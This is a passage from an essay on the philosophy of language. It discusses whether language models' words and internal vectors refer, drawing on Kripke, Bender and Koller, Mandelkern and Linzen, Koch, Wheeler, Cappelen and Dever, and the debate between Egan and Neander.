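| Speculators who apply | Correct flags if the output means "high risk" | Correct flags if it means "speculator, or high-risk non-speculator" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 240 of 300 | 290 of 300 |
| 10 | 195 of 210 | 200 of 210 |

With 100 speculators, the bank can learn more on the second reading. A flag that is right about speculators only half the time doesn't give the bank knowledge of their risk, even when it happens to be right. With 10 speculators, the two readings are almost equally reliable, and the first is more informative. If the bank's policy is never to lend to speculators, it only needs to know about everyone else, which again favours "high risk".

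Success matters more here than in Kripke's account, since a bank can't learn who is high risk from flags that are usually wrong. But SmartCredit's output could then mean different things in two towns, or change its meaning when the bank changes its lending policy. That may be acceptable for a tool. This account doesn't answer Harnad, because reference still depends on what an interpreter wants to know, and the interpreter's knowledge already has content.

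Cappelen and Dever leave some harder cases open, including one in which a cancer detector keeps adjusting its categories after training until it disagrees with many of the original labels. It may have become better at finding cancer, found a medically sounder category that only partly overlaps with what doctors call cancer, or drifted to a useless mixture of blood measurements. The training labels are the same in all three cases, so we can't use them to determine whether the program has corrected its mistakes or begun to represent something other than cancer. Patients' results would reveal the useless mixture, but a program that had found the sounder category might help patients just as much as one that had become better at finding cancer.

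### The octopus, the ants and the logic student

Unlike SmartCredit, language models produce words that people were already using. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that this isn't enough for a model to learn what the words mean. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages two stranded English speakers send each other. It can chat about coconuts without ever having come across one. But when an islander facing a bear asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what the words stand for. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, and they argue that a system exposed only to the form of language can't learn which intentions go with which words.

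The bear example tests whether the octopus can give useful advice, which is a poor test of reference. An octopus that had intercepted more messages might give excellent advice about bears whether or not its words referred to them, and Martha refers to Obama even though she couldn't pick him out of a crowd.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two appearances of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants happen to trace it in the sand. In the other, a student called Luke texts it to a friend after reading it in a short article, which is all he has ever read about Peano. Gödel proved this, so Luke has said something false about Peano. The ants' pattern isn't about anyone, because it lacks the history that connects Luke's word "Peano" to the man. The text that trains a language model has such a history too, so the model's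 input is more than bare form, even if the model has no access to that history.

Mandelkern and Linzen doubt that a speaker needs much of an intention in order to refer. Luke intends to talk about whoever proved the theorem. If that intention determined what he refers to, his "Peano" would refer to Gödel, which it doesn't. Perhaps a speaker must at least intend, without thinking about it, to use words as the surrounding community does. Small children seem to manage this. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model could, and warn against holding it to a higher standard than children.

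They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and learned to exchange text messages through a screen. Most people would presumably accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano, despite his isolation. But Izzy also writes "Get me out of here!", and it's natural to suppose that he means it. The example shows that someone with a mind could refer to things without having had contact with them, but not that a system without a mind could.

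### Water and oxygen again

Ostertag (2025) replies in *Language Models and Externalism* that a word's history alone can't give the word its referent. The history of "water" explains why the word refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, the lookalike liquid on Twin Earth, because XYZ was never part of that history. But every sample of water also contained oxygen, so the history can't explain why the word doesn't refer to oxygen, a problem Dretske also faced.

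Ostertag argues that deferring to chemists would not by itself settle what ordinary speakers refer to with "water", because chemists don't use the word only for pure samples of H₂O. They also ask for a glass of water. Even at work, a chemist who needs a warm bath for a reaction will accept a mixture of isotopes that would ruin a more sensitive experiment. To defer only to the right uses, speakers would need the beliefs and abilities that the appeal to history was supposed to make unnecessary.

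This objection is strong against a theory of how "water" first came to refer to H₂O, but less damaging to the claim that language models inherit reference. Whatever the explanation, people's word "water" does refer to water and not to oxygen, and a model might take over that referent, as a child does, without having to settle again what the word refers to. Ostertag's second point matters more for inheritance because it concerns the condition for joining the chain. Kripke required an intention at every link, so a model that can't intend to preserve a word's reference isn't part of the chain. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could refer if the model had such intentions, or if reference turned out not to need them, but he doubts both.

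### Could the training replace the intention?

Koch assumes that language models have no intentions, and argues that their words refer anyway. On his reading, Kripke's condition doesn't require people to form a new intention each time they use a name, since they mostly use names automatically. Once a speaker has learned a name, it is enough that she doesn't decide to use it differently. When she first learns it, though, something must connect her future use to other people's past use. Koch thinks that this connection comes from an intention in humans but from design in language models, because engineers build them to use words just as their training text does. A model can't decide to name an aardvark Napoleon, so it doesn't need an intention to prevent this.

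Koch's argument depends on what "use words just as the text does" means. Training makes a model put words in the same places as people do, which isn't obviously the same as using them for the same things. Suppose a prankster swaps "Peano" and "Gödel" throughout the training text, and the model then writes, "Gödel published axioms for arithmetic in 1889", which Peano in fact did. Each "Gödel" in the altered text stands where an author wrote "Peano", so on Koch's account the sentence is arguably about Peano, and true. Readers will take it to be about Gödel, and false. As with the two filters, the model could pass or fail any number of tests without the results settling which reading is right.

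Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, rejects the chains. He compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy, where what the philosophers meant makes no difference. He thinks reference does require an intention, but it needn't be the model's. On his account, a chatbot's sentences are true or false because its designers built it to produce true and relevant ones, much as a thermostat's display can be right about the temperature although the thermostat intends nothing. Similarly, a bank's automatic message to "Samuel" refers to a particular customer, even if no employee has him in mind, because the bank and its customers set up the system for that purpose.

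Part of Wheeler's case against Koch is weak because he relies on ChatGPT's description of how it works. That description reflects what people have written about such systems, as ChatGPT's own output acknowledged. His positive account also has a gap. The designers have never heard of most of the people named in their model's output, so they can't have intended "Peano" to refer to Peano in particular. At most they intended the model to use names as English speakers do. That intention gives "Peano" the right referent only because English speakers had already given it one, so Wheeler still needs the human chains, though he connects the model to them in a different way.

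On Wheeler's view, the sentence from the prankster's model is clearly about Gödel, and false, because the designers wanted the model to use ordinary English. Success matters for the system as a whole, since he thinks the designers' intentions create a competent user of language only if they succeed. A chatbot that produced only gibberish wouldn't refer to anyone, whatever its designers intended. But once the design works, an individual sentence can be false without failing to refer.

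In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green also considers Koch's strategy needlessly controversial and offers an alternative inspired by J. L. Austin, the philosopher of speech acts. Koch defends the chains in a reply, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* (2025).

### From the word to the vector

All these arguments concern the words a model produces. Suppose they work, and "Peano" on the screen refers to Peano. Does the vector inside the model that led to the word refer to him too?

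A system's internal state needn't refer to what its words refer to. A printer's memory holds a pattern of bits that makes it print "Paris". The printed word refers to a city, but the bits are at most a code for the shapes of five letters. Nobody ever used the AI system's internal vector to talk about Peano, so the vector isn't a link in any chain of speakers. It might stand for the mathematician or for the word "Peano", or it might be a step in a calculation that stands for nothing.

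Ambiguous words suggest that the vector contributes more to reference than the printer's bits do. If a model writes "Kim won't eat the kiwi", the history of "kiwi" leads to both a fruit and a bird, so we have to decide which one the sentence is about. Mandelkern and Linzen point to research on BERT, an earlier language model, which found that its vectors for an ambiguous word form separate clusters for different senses. If the vector helps determine the word's referent, it can't simply get its own referent from the word. But the model could distinguish the two senses just by tracking which words occur nearby.

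A state that occurs with "dog", the French "chien" and a photograph of a dog, and that the model uses in the same way each time, would be better evidence. Such a state is unlikely to stand for one word. Inheritance alone wouldn't be enough to show that it stands for dogs, however, so we would need a theory based on causes, functions or success.

SmartCredit raises the same problem. Lucie points to a neuron in the middle of the network, whose output begins with 13,483, and asks what that number means. The bank tells her it means nothing by itself. Cappelen and Dever leave the question open and start with the final output, which they regard as an easier case. Their account of training applies most directly to that output, because the programmers compared it with people's labels. The programmers never compared 13,483 with anything. The mail filter's score is like SmartCredit's final output in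 this respect, but most states in a large network are more like Lucie's neuron.

### A label for which nobody has a word

Inheritance helps even less when people have no word to pass on. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever imagine a community where people have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, traffic data and much else, and identifies a crucial factor, singling out some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be a new disease, which we could name, but it might instead cut across all our categories, so that no description in our language would pick it out.

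Cappelen and Dever call such content alien, and suggest two ways of dealing with it. One is to find something in our own language that is close enough. "I am in pain" doesn't mean exactly what "ouch" means, but we can often use it instead. The other is to adopt the system's category as our own. If a red light comes on whenever the system detects the factor, we could introduce the word "gloobish" for that factor.

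There are two ways to do this. "Gloobish" could mean "having whatever feature the system picks out when its light comes on". This is easy to stipulate but tells us almost nothing, since we could define a word in the same way from a sentence in a language we can't read. Or "gloobish" could mean the feature itself, and our deference to the system would explain how the word came to mean that. Cappelen and Dever want the second option but aren't sure it is possible. Deferring to someone may involve respecting their knowledge, as Putnam relied on experts to tell elms from beeches, and an AI system may not be a suitable object of respect.

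In this case people would take over reference from the system, so the system's label must already refer to something. Anyone who thinks that all such reference comes from people has to deny that it does. They would say that the red light meant nothing until someone found a use for it, and that "gloobish" refers to whatever its first users decided to call by that name. Someone who bases content on causes or functions can accept that the label referred to the factor all along.

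Practical success wouldn't decide between these views. Suppose doctors treat everyone the system flags and people start to live longer. This would be good evidence that the system has found something real, but the doctors might still be unable to tell whether a surprising new flag was a discovery or a mistake. With a surprising use of the word "spam", they could at least check it against how people have used the word in the past.

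Familiar words could also have alien content. Cappelen and Dever point out that an output such as "Lucie is high risk" may not mean what it means in English, even though it has the form of an English sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen, Koch, and Wheeler each give a reason to think that such outputs do have their English meanings, at least when they come from language models. None of these reasons applies to a nameless feature that a sparse autoencoder finds inside such a model.

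### Is "spam" only a gloss?

This matters less on Frances Egan's general view of computational explanation. She thinks that a computational theory explains what a system does by specifying the mathematical function it computes and how it computes it. For the mail filter, that would be the weighted sum and the threshold. If a theorist adds that the score represents spam, that is a gloss. It connects the mathematics to the task we wanted to understand by showing how computing this function amounts to sorting mail in the filter's usual surroundings.

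Different purposes can then justify different glosses. Biologists who disagree about what a frog's state represents may just be interested in different things, and the providers of the two identical filters could each describe their own filter to suit their purposes. Theorists choose the gloss according to their interests, so nothing in the filter needs to intend to refer. Success is part of what the gloss helps to explain, so a filter that sorted mail no better than chance would give us little reason to use the word "spam". Once we have adopted the gloss, we can still count individual decisions as errors.

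Karen Neander replied that content is part of the explanation itself. Scientists who study how a toad recognises prey want to know how its brain processes visual information when it is working properly. "Properly" refers to the functions that natural selection gave the parts of the brain, and scientists' interests can't change those functions. An animal's states can therefore misrepresent things whether or not anyone finds it useful to describe them that way.

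Neander's reply is convincing only if functions are definite enough to settle what a representation refers to. Her disagreement with Millikan about the frog gives some reason to doubt that they are. For a mail filter, Egan's account seems adequate as long as everyone has the same purpose. But when a sender complains that the filter wrongly junked a newsletter, the sender and the provider may each have a gloss that suits their own purpose. Egan can explain why both glosses are available, but not which one they should use.
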